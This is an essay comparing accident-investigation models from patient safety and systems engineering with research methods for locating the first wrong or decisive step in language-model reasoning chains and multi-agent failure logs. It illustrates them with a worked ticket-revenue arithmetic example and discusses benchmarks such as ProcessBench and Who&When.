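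James Reason's 1990 Swiss cheese model describes defences against accidents as layers with holes in them. The layers range from managers' decisions to the checklists of frontline staff. Holes close to the accident, such as a nurse's mistake, are called active failures, and those further back, such as a gap in training or a badly designed machine, are called latent conditions. The holes open, close and move, and an accident happens when they line up. Both kinds are causes, but latent conditions deserve particular attention because one can lead to many different active failures. For example, a flaw in a radiotherapy training programme could result in a badly positioned patient one day and a badly outlined tumour the next.

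Adding another layer helps less if the layers share a weakness. In Wong and Pawlicki's example, a second physicist checks each treatment plan, but both physicists may miss the same error if the clinic is too busy. In version A, a second independent check as good as the first would reduce the share of wrong answers from 9% to 2.7%. But if the same misunderstanding caused the slip and made every check miss it, 30% of the answers would be wrong however many checks there were.

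In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems have parts that affect each other in unexpected ways and too quickly for anyone to step in. In such systems, small failures will sometimes combine in a way that no designer foresaw and cause an accident. Each failure may be trivial, and it makes little sense to pick out one of them as the cause.

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer, described how safeguards wear away gradually as workers try to save effort and organisations try to save money. Each adjustment seems reasonable to the person who makes it, but the adjustments add up until someone crosses the boundary of safe performance. The last person to act may have done only what everyone had been doing for months.

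Nancy Leveson's STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, 2004) treats safety as a problem of control. Anyone who controls part of a system, whether a regulator, a manager or a frontline worker, needs a suitable goal, a way to act, an accurate picture of the system and feedback about its state. An accident happens when control is inadequate at one or more levels, which is possible even if no component has failed. Similarly, every step in version D of the theatre sum is true, but nothing ensures that the AI model subtracts the hall fee or compares its answer with the question.

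Wong and Pawlicki give an example in which the causes form a loop. Frontline staff do something unsafe partly because managers wrote a flawed procedure, and the procedure is flawed partly because the staff had not reported earlier incidents. This seems a better reason than Cook's to doubt that every accident has a root cause, since tracing the causes backwards leads back to the starting point.

An investigator's choice of model would affect both the diagnosis and the repair in version A:

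| Model | What caused the wrong answer | A likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich's dominoes | The slip, which made the later figures wrong | Train the model to multiply better |
| Reason's layers of defence | The slip, the failed check and whatever makes them likely | Improve the check and look for a shared weakness |
| Perrow's interacting failures | The coincidence of a slip and a missed check | Leave time for someone to look at the answer before anyone uses it |
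| Leveson's STAMP | A check with no information from outside the model | Get feedback from a calculator |

All four diagnoses are compatible with the same facts. They differ in how far they go beyond the slip itself.

### Stopping rules and hindsight

Every cause has causes of its own, so an investigator must decide when to stop looking. Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, writes that identifying the causes of an accident afterwards "depends on a pragmatic stop-rule". In the five whys method, the investigator stops after asking "why" five times. Investigators can also stop at a "cause of mutual convenience", though this is not a stated rule.

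The National Patient Safety Foundation tells teams investigating accidents not to stop at human error. If a well-meaning, well-trained person makes a mistake in their usual working conditions, something in those conditions made the mistake easier, and a colleague could make it too. The rule is also meant to help teams find something the hospital can change. A court deciding whether a doctor was negligent would have reason to stop at a different cause.

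Definitions of the faulty step in an agent's run contain stopping rules too. Under the definition Jin and colleagues use, the investigator goes back to the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Two people can apply this rule to the same run and the same corrections and get the same answer, whereas they may get different answers with the five whys. But the rule doesn't explain why the model made the mistake at that step.

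Hindsight affects which events look like mistakes. Wong and Pawlicki define hindsight bias as the tendency to overestimate one's ability to have foreseen an incident. Once we know that a patient received the wrong lens, a second lens in the operating room looks like an obvious danger. It may have looked harmless to staff who had often seen a spare lens there without trouble. Cook considers hindsight the main obstacle to investigating accidents. He describes everything practitioners do as a gamble, because they act without knowing the outcome, and says people tend to recognise the gamble only when it fails.

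To reduce this bias, Wong and Pawlicki recommend looking closely at the context in which people acted, including what they knew and how busy they were. This helps, but investigators still know the outcome when they choose which parts of the context to examine.

### From root causes to contributory factors

Defenders of root cause analysis can fairly say that its critics attack a crude version of it. The National Patient Safety Foundation objects to the name because it suggests a single cause, and kept it only because hospitals were so used to it. It added a second A, for "action", to make RCA2. In its guidelines, the foundation tells teams to look for several contributing factors and not to stop at the first. England's earlier rules on serious incidents also defined the method as a search for "the factors that contributed to an incident" and looked beyond the individuals concerned. Haylor,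 Sparkes and colleagues (2025) quote this definition in *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of how mental health services investigate suicides. Most of the literature they reviewed criticised the method as too simple for such deaths, but some authors had found it useful.

The London Protocol, a British method published in 2004, aimed from the start to examine the system. *Systems analysis of clinical incidents* (Vincent, Irving and colleagues, 2025), which describes the protocol's new edition, reports that its developers called it "systems analysis" and wanted to use an incident as a "window on the system". A 2006 article about the protocol in HealthManagement called the root cause perspective misleading. *From Blame to Learning* explains that investigators who use the new edition consider eight levels of contributing factors, from the patient and the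 task to the management of the organisation and the institutions around it.

Official guidance in England has since moved the same way. NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (version 1.3, September 2025) tells investigators that "learning should not focus on uncovering a (root) cause" and that they should explore several contributory factors and how these interact. It acknowledges that root cause analysis was meant to be system-based, but says that in practice it encouraged simple accounts of cause and effect. The guide recommends a six-part framework covering people, tasks, tools and technology, work surroundings, the organisation and the outside world. It also allows hospitals to investigate fewer incidents and spend more effort on improvements when they already understand the contributory factors.

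HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, reported on the new policy in 2025, three years after it began. Its report, *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, found that staff welcomed the change, especially the move away from blaming individuals. But many had learned the new framework's terms without learning how to use it. Beginners tended to sort their findings into separate "buckets", one for each part of the framework, without explaining how the factors affected each other. Some staff said they had to limit their reports to problems that their own organisation could fix quickly. HSSIB based these findings on interviews with its own investigators and teachers, so they are second-hand evidence about what hospitals do.

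A list of factors such as a tired nurse, a broken printer and a crowded ward is more complete than a single root cause, but it doesn't explain why the patient got the wrong medicine. To explain that, an investigator would have to say which factors were needed together and which made no difference.

There is also little evidence that the newer methods prevent more harm. Vincent and colleagues searched for studies of incident analysis in health care from 1990 to 2024 and found 20 that met their criteria. Only five examined the process of analysis itself, and none compared methods directly. People who had used the methods considered root cause analysis simple and accessible but weak at capturing wider influences, and considered the more systemic methods better at this but demanding of expertise. Criticisms of the old practice are therefore better supported than any particular replacement.

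### How far the comparison with reasoning chains holds

Investigators reconstruct a hospital incident from an incomplete record of medical notes, staff rotas and interviews. Peerally and colleagues point out that these sources vary in reliability and that the interviews depend on what staff are willing and able to say. Investigators also cannot repeat the incident with one thing changed. Some hospitals restage real incidents as simulations so that staff can learn from them, but a simulation cannot reproduce everything that mattered in the original incident.

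A computer can store every word of a reasoning chain, and a developer can rerun it many times with one step changed. Agent runs are harder to repeat, but they usually leave a better record than a surgical operation does. The criticisms that root cause analysis lacks evidence and relies on untestable guesses are therefore much weaker for AI systems.

The criticism of weak remedies also needs revising for language models. The National Patient Safety Foundation considers retraining weak partly because it affects only the people who receive it, and staff forget or leave. When a developer retrains a language model, every copy of the new version has the change. An instruction to "check your multiplication carefully" resembles the hospital's poster, but a developer can measure its effect by running the model many times with and without it, whereas the hospital with the wrong lenses had no comparable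 evidence.

Hindsight has less influence on how people grade arithmetic, because 12 × 15 = 170 is false whether or not the final answer is right. It matters more when a step is a judgement, such as an agent's decision to trust a web page. Someone who knows that the price on the page was wrong may think the agent should have looked elsewhere, even if the page seemed reliable at the time. Developers can guard against this in a way hospitals rarely can, by showing a grader only the chosen step and the steps before it, mixing failed runs with successful ones, and revealing the outcomes afterwards.

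The objection to a single cause holds whenever a failure has joint causes, as in version A, because even with a complete record and unlimited reruns, no one error would be the real cause. Cook's argument applies less well to a chain without defences. If version A had no check and every other step were reliable, the slip would be enough to make the answer wrong, and blaming step 1 alone would be reasonable. The more checks, tools and other models a developer adds, the more the system resembles the ones Cook had in mind.

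Rasmussen's point about stopping rules also applies to AI systems. Someone who reads only the transcript will trace an error no further back than the first line, even if the explanation lies in the model's training or the design of a tool. Convenience can influence where an investigation stops in a software company as it does in a hospital, for instance if the investigating team can edit the prompt but has no say over the model.

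Card's objection to the fifth why applies almost unchanged to reasoning chains. The earliest error is not always the best one to repair. A calculator that checked every multiplication would catch the slip in step 1 whatever caused it, just as a scanner that requires a wristband would protect patients whether the printer jammed or a nurse was in a hurry.

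## The first wrong step

The first wrong step in a chain of reasoning is the earliest step that is false or does not follow from what comes before it, whether or not the final answer is correct. Researchers ask graders to find this error more often than any other, though it may not be the best one to repair.

### Training a grader on human labels

Graders learn to recognise wrong steps from examples. The best-known collection is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues made at OpenAI. It has about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to hard mathematics problems, all written by a version of GPT-4. The people who labelled the steps knew the correct final answer but did not see a worked solution, as seeing one might have biased them towards its method.

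The researchers then trained a language model, called a process reward model, to predict these labels. After each step of a solution, the model estimates the probability that the step is correct. Multiplying the probabilities gives a score for the whole solution, so a solution whose three steps get 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3 scores about 0.26. To test the model, the researchers sampled many solutions to each of 500 problems and selected the one with the highest score. The selected solution was correct for 78% of the problems. The process reward model also beat a grader trained only on final answers, however many solutions there were to choose from.

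### Why the labellers stopped at the first mistake

In an early phase of the project, which produced about 5% of the labels, labellers judged several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all of them were bad. They spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions, so for most of the project the researchers instead showed them complete solutions and ended the task at the first step marked negative.

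Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for stopping there, neither of which concerns what caused the failure. First, they wanted a fair comparison with grading by outcome. Both kinds of label show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, and labels up to the first mistake add only its location. Labels on later steps would have given the process grader a further advantage. Second, stopping there limits the labelling work. When a problem has no easily checked answer, judging whether a solution is correct already requires looking for its first mistake.

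*AutoPRM* (2024) follows a slightly different convention, taken from Uesato and colleagues (2022). Annotators find the first "significant error", and every step before it counts as correct and every step after it as incorrect. A significant error is a step that is incorrect or that puts the correct solution out of reach unless the model revises it. The slip in version C of the theatre sum meets only the first of these two tests, because it is incorrect but the model reached the right answer without revising it.

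### A label that never returns to "right"

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, state the rule formally. Let τ*ₜ* be the prefix that ends with step *t*, and let *y*(τ*ₜ*) be 1 if that prefix contains an error and 0 if it does not. Adding another step cannot remove an error that is already in the text, so

*y*(τ*ₜ*₊₁) ≥ *y*(τ*ₜ*).

The labels of a five-step chain might be 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. They can change only once, and the first wrong step is where they change, which is the smallest *t* for which *y*(τ*ₜ*) = 1. The first wrong step in a chain with any error is therefore unique by definition, like the root-cause step of Jin and colleagues.

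### ProcessBench

ProcessBench, by Zheng and colleagues, is a widely used test of whether a grader can find this step. It contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote to problems from four collections, ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. Half the solutions in each collection have the right final answer. The grader has to name the earliest step that contains an error or say that there are no errors.

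The experts who labelled the solutions looked for four main kinds of error: wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications that affect whether the solution is valid. Even those with doctoral-level training hesitated when unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. A solution stayed in the benchmark only if three experts out of at most five agreed on the label. About 30% failed this test, so the remaining ones have a comparatively clear first error.

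The score combines two rates. If *a* is the share of flawed solutions in which the grader names exactly the right step, and *b* is the share of flawless solutions that it passes, the score is

F1 = 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*).

This keeps a grader from scoring well by approving every solution. In figures that Jia and colleagues reproduce, one small model passed all the flawless grade-school solutions but located only 15.5% of the errors, and scored 26.8 out of 100.

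In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, had the highest average score, 87.9. GPT-4o scored 61.9. The best process reward model then available scored 42.1, and its score fell from 70.8 on the grade-school problems to 21.0 on the hardest collection. A model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K did better, at 56.5. General-purpose models had an advantage because they could reason about a solution before judging it.

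More recent results come mostly from papers that compare methods. The best 7-billion-parameter grader that Jia and colleagues trained on final answers alone averaged 40.2. A 4-billion-parameter grader reached 64.3 after training on data that recorded whether each solution contained an error, but not where. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) separates the step where an error arises from the step where it becomes visible. For example, nobody may notice a miscounted row of seats until a later step calls for half a seat. With four different underlying models, its method located 68% to 81% of the errors in the grade-school solutions and passed 91% to 95% of the flawless ones, for F1 scores of 79 to 87. These results don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do, and those models are far better at mathematics than o1-mini was.

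Two graders can also disagree because they have different standards. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a grader to mark the first step that is not justified, even if the step is true and the gap does no harm. Such a grader should flag some solutions earlier than the experts did. At three successive points in training, it placed 158, 236 and then 379 flags before the experts' step. *LeanPRM* attributes most of its disagreement with ProcessBench to this difference in convention, but did not test the explanation. The last rise took only 50 training updates, and a fixed difference in convention does not obviously explain it. Still, the standards do differ, so two competent graders could each find a unique first wrong step in the same chain and name different steps.

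### Valid steps from a wrong number

In version A of the theatre sum, step 1 is the first wrong step. Steps 2 and 3 are harder to label. Each is locally correct, given what came before, because 170 − 20 = 150 and 150 × £8 = £1,200. But both are globally wrong, because the theatre does not have 150 seats to sell and a full house does not bring in £1,200.

Jia and colleagues count a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow, so both steps are wrong by their definition. Someone who checked only whether each conclusion follows would accept both. Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of such steps debatable, so they ask only for the earliest error.

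Another option is to check truth and validity separately. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, describe a tool called ReasonDiag that looks up factual claims on the web and uses a logic solver to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. In their example, a model is asked how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It gives the launch year as 1992 instead of 1990, then sets out to subtract 1992 from 2025. The subtraction follows logically from the date the model gave, but it is wrong because that date is wrong.

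Stopping at the first error avoids the problem of labelling steps 2 and 3, but it also hides any new errors later on. The prefix labels are already 1 by the time the check fails in version A or the price is misread in version B, so neither error changes them. *GPRM* (2026) contrasts ProcessBench with PRMBench, which requires a grader to find every wrong step, not just the first.

A chain of reasoning can have a first wrong step and still reach the right answer, as version C does. It can also reach a wrong answer when every step is true, as version D does. A grader could count D's missing hall fee as an omission, but would have to decide which step should have mentioned it. Zheng and colleagues removed cases from ProcessBench if the answer was wrong but the experts found no error. These made up less than 1% of the solutions.

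### Discarding later steps or labelling prefixes

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, try to detect errors from a model's internal computation. They need clean examples of right and wrong steps, and they discard everything after the first error.

The way Zhao and colleagues label arithmetic shows why the later steps are hard to judge. After each step, they ask the model to write down what remains of the expression, and a program checks whether this still has the same value as the original. The theatre sum starts as (12 × 15 − 20) × 8, which is 1,280. After the slip, (170 − 20) × 8 remains, which is 1,200, so step 1 fails. In version A, step 2 also fails, although its subtraction is valid, because 150 × 8 is 1,200. In version C, step 2 passes because 160 × 8 is 1,280, even though the model subtracted the wrong number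 of seats. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an incorrect expression can happen to have the right value, so they also have a second language model judge the steps and keep only the labels on which it agrees with the program.

Jia and colleagues keep the later steps but attach the labels to prefixes. For version A, they only have to decide whether the text up to step 3 contains an error, which it does, and not whether step 3 is itself wrong. They use this approach to train a grader without any step labels. If the final answer is wrong, they assume that at least one prefix contains an error, and the grader has to learn which.

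The difficulty is that the last prefix includes all the others, so a grader can fit the training data by judging only that one. This is what happened when the researchers took the highest error probability among the prefixes as the verdict on the chain. The grader's predictions stayed near zero until the final step. They replaced the maximum with a weighted average of the error probabilities *pₜ*,

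*p̂* = Σ *wₜpₜ*, where *wₜ* = exp(*pₜ*/α) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*pⱼ*/α).

Every prefix gets some weight, and those that look more suspicious get more. A small α brings the result close to the maximum, and a large α brings it close to a plain average. The 7-billion-parameter grader that scored 40.2 used this method. The best competing grader trained on the same kind of model scored 38.1.

The method assumes that a chain has a wrong answer exactly when it contains a wrong step. Version C breaks this assumption. To test how much such cases matter, Jia and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the error-free chains in one training set with flawed chains labelled as correct. The average score fell from 64.3 to 62.0, so the assumption can be false fairly often and still be good enough for training.

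### Chains that correct themselves

A label that never returns to "right" suits a chain that never goes back over its work, but newer models often notice their mistakes and correct them. When the check in version A catches the slip, the chain might look like this:

| Step | Text | Follows from what came before? | Label under the prefix rule | Label if errors can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 15 = 170 | No | Wrong | Wrong |
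| 2 | 170 − 20 = 150 | Yes | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | 150 × £8 = £1,200 | Yes | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 | 12 × 15 is 180, not 170 | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| 5 | 180 − 20 = 160 | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| 6 | 160 × £8 = £1,280 | Yes | Wrong | Right |

The last column follows two rules from *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025). Under error propagation, a step is also incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it or trying a new approach. Under error cessation, a step is correct if it corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach.

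Yang and colleagues first tested whether existing graders could correctly judge solutions that contain self-corrections. They collected solutions with correct final answers, some free of errors and others with errors that the model had corrected. The best of three graders judged 98% of the error-free solutions correctly but only 88% of the self-corrected ones. The other two dropped from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%.

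They then had a reasoning model label steps according to the new rules and trained a 7-billion-parameter grader on 1.7 million examples. On their own step-level test, it had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the next best grader. Some of that lead is expected if the test follows the new rules, since the other graders had learned different ones. A comparison based on final answers is more convincing. Given 500 problems with 64 solutions each, the new grader chose correctly for 81.6% of the problems and the second-best grader for 77.8%, a difference of 19 problems. On a smaller set of harder competition problems, the new grader only tied with the best of the others.

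Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, turn the same idea into probabilities. Their grader estimates, for each step *t*, the probability *bₜ* that it breaks reasoning that was valid and the probability *rₜ* that it repairs reasoning that was not. If *vₜ* is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step *t*, then

*vₜ* = *vₜ*₋₁(1 − *bₜ*) + (1 − *vₜ*₋₁)*rₜ*, with *v*₀ = 1.

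Suppose the grader gives step 1 in the table a break probability of 0.9. The probability that the reasoning is valid falls to 0.1 and stays there through steps 2 and 3. If step 4 then gets a repair probability of 0.8 and no chance of a new break, the probability of validity rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. The older rule is the special case in which *rₜ* is always zero. PRM800K contains little evidence about repairs because its labels stop at the first error, so the grader must learn about them largely from final answers. Gan and colleagues report that the grader improved on a widely used process reward model by an average of 5.6% when guiding a model's search for a solution.

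If a model can correct its mistakes, the first wrong step in its reasoning may be harmless. Suppose the model corrects its multiplication and then misreads the ticket price. The multiplication is still the first wrong step, but the misread price makes the answer wrong. Someone who wanted a single step could instead choose the last uncorrected error, which is also unique by definition and is the better choice here.

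### Which steps the answer depends on

To tell whether an error still matters, a grader needs to know which later steps rely on it. People find this hard to work out from the text. Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, and four said they could not trace premises to conclusions when the reasoning branched or doubled back. ReasonDiag therefore draws a tree that links each step to its premises.

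Jia and colleagues propose a similar structure for grading. Each premise or conclusion is a node in a graph, with arrows leading to the conclusions the model derived from it. The graph contains an error if any node is false or does not follow from the nodes it was derived from. As with prefixes, adding nodes can never remove an error, but a model that withdraws a conclusion deletes nodes, which can remove the error. In the table above, step 4 would delete the 170 and the two figures derived from it. Their grader would judge the graph that remained after each step. They have not tested this proposal.

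In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a working system of this kind for logic puzzles, arithmetic puzzles and planning tasks. A language model identifies what each step does, such as deriving a result, making an assumption or rejecting a possibility. An ordinary program then adds the step to a tree and checks it against the results on the same branch. In one example, the model solving the puzzle split the problem into two cases at step 66, then contradicted the assumption behind the first case at step 90. A process reward model missed the contradiction and flagged step 112, where the solving model correctly abandoned the first case.

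Four experts confirmed 78% of the steps that ARBOR had flagged as unsupported deductions, but only 9% of those the process reward model had flagged. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the process reward model, because it had to flag its lowest-scoring steps until they covered as much text as the steps ARBOR flagged.

The tree also shows which errors the answer depends on. The path to most of the wrong answers, but few of the right ones, included a deduction that did not follow from earlier results. Other errors mainly wasted effort. Chains in which the model wrongly rejected a promising possibility were no more likely to end in a wrong answer than other chains of the same length on the same task, but the typical rejection wasted over a third of the chain's text. A wrong calculation that the model never uses would likewise be off the path, even if it came first.

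Li and colleagues developed ARBOR on one family of models and on tasks where a program can check whether a solution is still possible. They exclude mathematical proofs and agents' work, where it is much less clear what the tree should contain.

### Where the text goes wrong and why the run fails

Finding the first wrong step is useful because every step before it is sound by the grader's standard. A person or a model can keep those steps and start again from there, whatever happens later in the chain.

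The first wrong step doesn't explain why a run failed. In version A, seven out of ten runs whose first wrong step is step 1 still end with the right answer, because the check catches the error. To find out what would have prevented a failure, someone has to change a step and see whether the answer changes.

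## The decisive error and the last recoverable step

A decisive error is a mistake whose correction would turn a failed run into a successful one. Zhang and colleagues defined it this way in 2025 for Who&When, their collection of 184 annotated failures, which has become the standard test of failure attribution. But whether a mistake fits the definition depends on what we assume happens after the correction. Some researchers prefer to attribute the failure to the last recoverable step, the latest one at which a different choice could still have led to success.

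### The definition and the labels in Who&When

Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. To test a mistake at step *t* of a failed run, Zhang and colleagues imagine replacing it with a correct action. They leave the earlier steps unchanged and adjust the later ones "to ensure correctness". If τ′ is the resulting run, the mistake is decisive when

*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0.

If several errors are decisive, the earliest one is the answer. In version A of the theatre sum, correcting either the multiplication or the failed check gives £1,280, so both errors are decisive and the answer is step 1.

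The 184 failures come from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, each for a single task, and each accounts for one failure, with a log of at most ten steps. The other 58 failures come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents whose logs have up to 130 steps.

Three experts labelled the failures in three rounds. First they divided the logs among themselves and, for each one, named an agent, a step and a reason, and noted whether they were sure. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. They then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone was persuaded, rather than taking a majority vote. Finally, each expert checked another's labels, and they discussed any disagreements.

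Nobody corrected a step and reran the system, so the labels are judgements about what would have happened. The experts' instructions also differed from the formal definition. The experts had to choose the responsible agent first, and then a step by that agent. If several agents had made mistakes, they had to choose the one with "the most serious mistake", which may not be the earliest. They had to choose an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake, and the instructions allowed "some subjectivity". In version A, if one agent did the multiplication and another did the check, an expert could reasonably consider either mistake the more serious.

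### Scores since 2025

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the labelled step. They showed it the whole log at once, showed it one step at a time until it reported an error, or repeatedly asked it which half of the log contained the error. Going one step at a time worked best, but it found the exact step in only 14.2% of cases. On the short logs, GPT-4o found the step about 13% of the time when shown the whole log, below the 19% expected from guessing.

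Newer methods do much better. In October 2026, *DeFA* reported finding 48.9% to 52.7% of the labelled steps, depending on the language model it used. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace how an error passes from step to step and look for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. Their method found 50.0% of the labelled steps in the short logs and 32.8% in Magentic-One's. They used GPT-4o, as Zhang and colleagues had, so the improvement did not come from a newer model. Long runs are still difficult. In runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found only 17.2% of the labelled steps.

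*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate benchmark of 170 failed runs from 11 settings, with the critical failure step labelled in each run. Its method works out constraints that a run should satisfy, then checks every step against them. A language model uses the list of violations to select the critical step. Barke and colleagues report that the method was on average 75% better than earlier methods at locating steps. When the DeFA team tested it on Who&When, it found 35.9% to 39.7% of the labelled steps.

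Scores are higher when researchers plant the error themselves. Who&When Pro, a later benchmark, contains runs with a single planted error. Three models from 2026 that read the whole log at once found 68% to 72% of the errors in a sample of these runs, compared with 15% to 18% on the original Who&When. Planted errors may be easier to spot, and the newer benchmark accepts more than one answer for some runs. But the right answer is also clearer when the error was planted, so some of the original benchmark's difficulty may come from its labels.

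### What happens after the correction

In version B, the model makes the slip in step 1 and misreads the ticket price as £9 in step 3. The answer is whatever figure step 3 ends with. Suppose we correct one of these errors and leave the other alone. There are at least four ways to treat the steps that follow the correction:

| Treatment of later steps | Answer if we correct the slip | Answer if we correct the price | Decisive error |
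|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the text as written | £1,350 | £1,200 | None |
| Recompute them but keep their own mistakes | £1,440 | £1,200 | None |
| Let the model write them again | £1,280 or £1,440 | £1,200 | The slip, in some reruns |
| Make them ideal | £1,280 | £1,200, or £1,280 if a later step may revise the slip | The slip |

If we leave the later steps as written, correcting the slip changes nothing, because step 2 still starts from 170. If we recompute them, step 3 uses the corrected number of seats, but the model still multiplies it by £9.

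Suppose we correct the slip and have the model rewrite the later steps, and it misreads the price in 30% of reruns. The slip is then decisive in the other 70%. If the model misread the price because the question was badly laid out, it might do so again nearly every time, and correcting the slip would hardly ever help.

Who&When assumes that every step after the corrected one is ideal. Under this assumption, correcting the first mistake in a failed run leaves no mistakes at all, so the run succeeds unless the task was impossible. The earliest decisive error is therefore always the first mistake, even if that mistake did no harm. For example, if the model corrected its mistaken multiplication and then misread the price, the multiplication would still be the decisive error. Zhang and colleagues point out that some mistakes in a failed run do not lead to the failure, but their formula does not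 exclude these.

They may have meant only that the later steps should be consistent with the correction. That would avoid the problem, but version B would then have no decisive error.

Researchers who use the benchmark have described the test differently. Liao and colleagues allow "the subsequent execution to unfold accordingly", and DeFA's test is whether the run would succeed if it continued from the corrected state. Both descriptions are closer to letting the model write the later steps again. In practice, both methods use a language model to judge what would happen, and both are scored against the same labels.

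*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the definition to cover failures that no single correction would prevent. In such cases, the decisive error is the one whose correction reduces the failure most. To estimate each step's contribution, the method has a language model write a corrected version of the whole run. It then joins the first *i* corrected steps to the rest of the original text, has a model simulate the outcome, and measures how similar that outcome is to the right answer. The contribution of step *i* is the increase in similarity from adding its correction to the earlier ones.

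If we apply this to version B by hand, the answer stays at £1,350 after we correct steps 1 and 2, because step 3 still reads 150 × £9. It becomes £1,280 only when we correct step 3 as well. The method therefore attributes the error entirely to step 3, although the slip in step 1 would have been enough to make the answer wrong. A simulating model might carry the corrected figures forward and so reduce this bias towards late steps, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will.

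One Who&When failure shows how much the choice can matter. The agents had to find a missing character in a short computer program. At step 8, a web agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language's symbols. At step 9, the coordinating agent passed them on without checking them, and at step 12 a third agent made up a solution from them. Wang and colleagues consider step 12 the decisive error because correcting it helped most. But correcting step 8 would have been enough if the later steps had been ideal. So if the incomplete definitions count as a mistake, Who&When's formula gives step 8 or an earlier step.

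### Rerunning the system

If researchers correct a step and let the system continue from there, they don't have to guess what it would have done. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that researchers commonly define a cause by what would happen if it were changed, yet identify causes by reading transcripts. They argue that anyone who blames something in an agent's history should change it and run the agent again, or use a method that has passed such a test.

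Such a test depends on restoring the starting point accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state and ran a fixed script from it, with no language model involved. The restored state matched the saved one exactly, but the run that followed differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the random number sequence that determined when a tool would fail, and including it fixed the problem. Comparing restored copies with one another would not have revealed the omission, because five copies always agreed.

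These differences did not change the final result in any of the 24 cases, perhaps because the script retried failed tools. A language model might react differently to an unexpected tool failure, but the experiment did not test this.

### Trying several corrections

*CausalFlow* attributes a failure to a step if any one of *K* proposed corrections to that step makes the run succeed. With *K* = 3, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). In the remaining runs, no single-step correction it tried worked. Some of these runs may have contained two errors that were each enough to cause failure, as version B does. In others, the agent may never have found the information it needed, or the proposed corrections may have been poor.

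Increasing *K* can add steps to the list of responsible ones but can never remove any. If each proposal has an independent chance *p* of rescuing the run, the step counts as responsible with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

For *p* = 0.1, this is 27% with three proposals, 65% with ten and over 99% with fifty. As *K* grows, every step that has any chance of leading to a rescue will eventually be counted as responsible, so the number of responsible steps depends partly on how many proposals are tried.

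Part of that chance may have nothing to do with the correction. If we reword step 3 of version A without changing its figures and let the model continue, the check in step 4 runs again and catches the slip 70% of the time. With *K* = 3, the harmless step 3 would count as responsible in 97% of tests.

CausalFlow's results suggest that the list of responsible steps can be long. In one test with *K* = 5, on 100 failed runs from grade-school mathematics, 615 of 825 steps had at least two successful proposals. That is an average of more than six responsible steps per run, although the paper reports elsewhere that a large fraction of failures come from one to three steps.

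These figures may be too high, because a language model predicted the outcomes on the mathematics problems. The model that proposed corrections was also given the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Hiding the answer made almost no difference in mathematics, but on a set of hard search questions it reduced the share of proposed corrections that succeeded from 63% to 41%. When the answer was visible, some of the successful corrections on those questions probably included information that the agent could not have had at that step.

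Researchers can account for lucky reruns by also rerunning the original step. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this in a benchmark for models that diagnose failures. The tested model chooses a step and proposes one replacement action. The researchers restore the state before that step, make the replacement and let the original agent continue, repeating this process five times. They do the same with the agent's original action as a placebo, and subtract the original action's success rate from the replacement's.

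In version A, rewording step 3 would score 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, as it should. Correcting the slip would score 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, because the system would always reach the right answer with the correction and would reach it 70% of the time without it. Correcting the check would score 1, because the run always fails once the check has missed the slip. The placebo therefore removes credit for luck, but it also gives higher scores to corrections made after the system has lost its own chances to recover. Canale and Soulis largely avoid this bias by keeping only failures from which the agent rarely recovers when they restart it.

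### When failure becomes inevitable

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* lists finding the point at which a failure became inevitable as one aim of failure analysis. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the faulty step in their benchmark, TraceElephant, as that point. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses the error two steps later, they blame the fact-checking agent, because the run was still recoverable until then.

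The last-recoverable rule defines the faulty step as the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. In version A, the run can still succeed after steps 1, 2 and 3, because the check in step 4 may catch the slip. Once the check misses it, the model will answer £1,200. The rule gives step 4, while the earliest-error rule in Who&When gives step 1.

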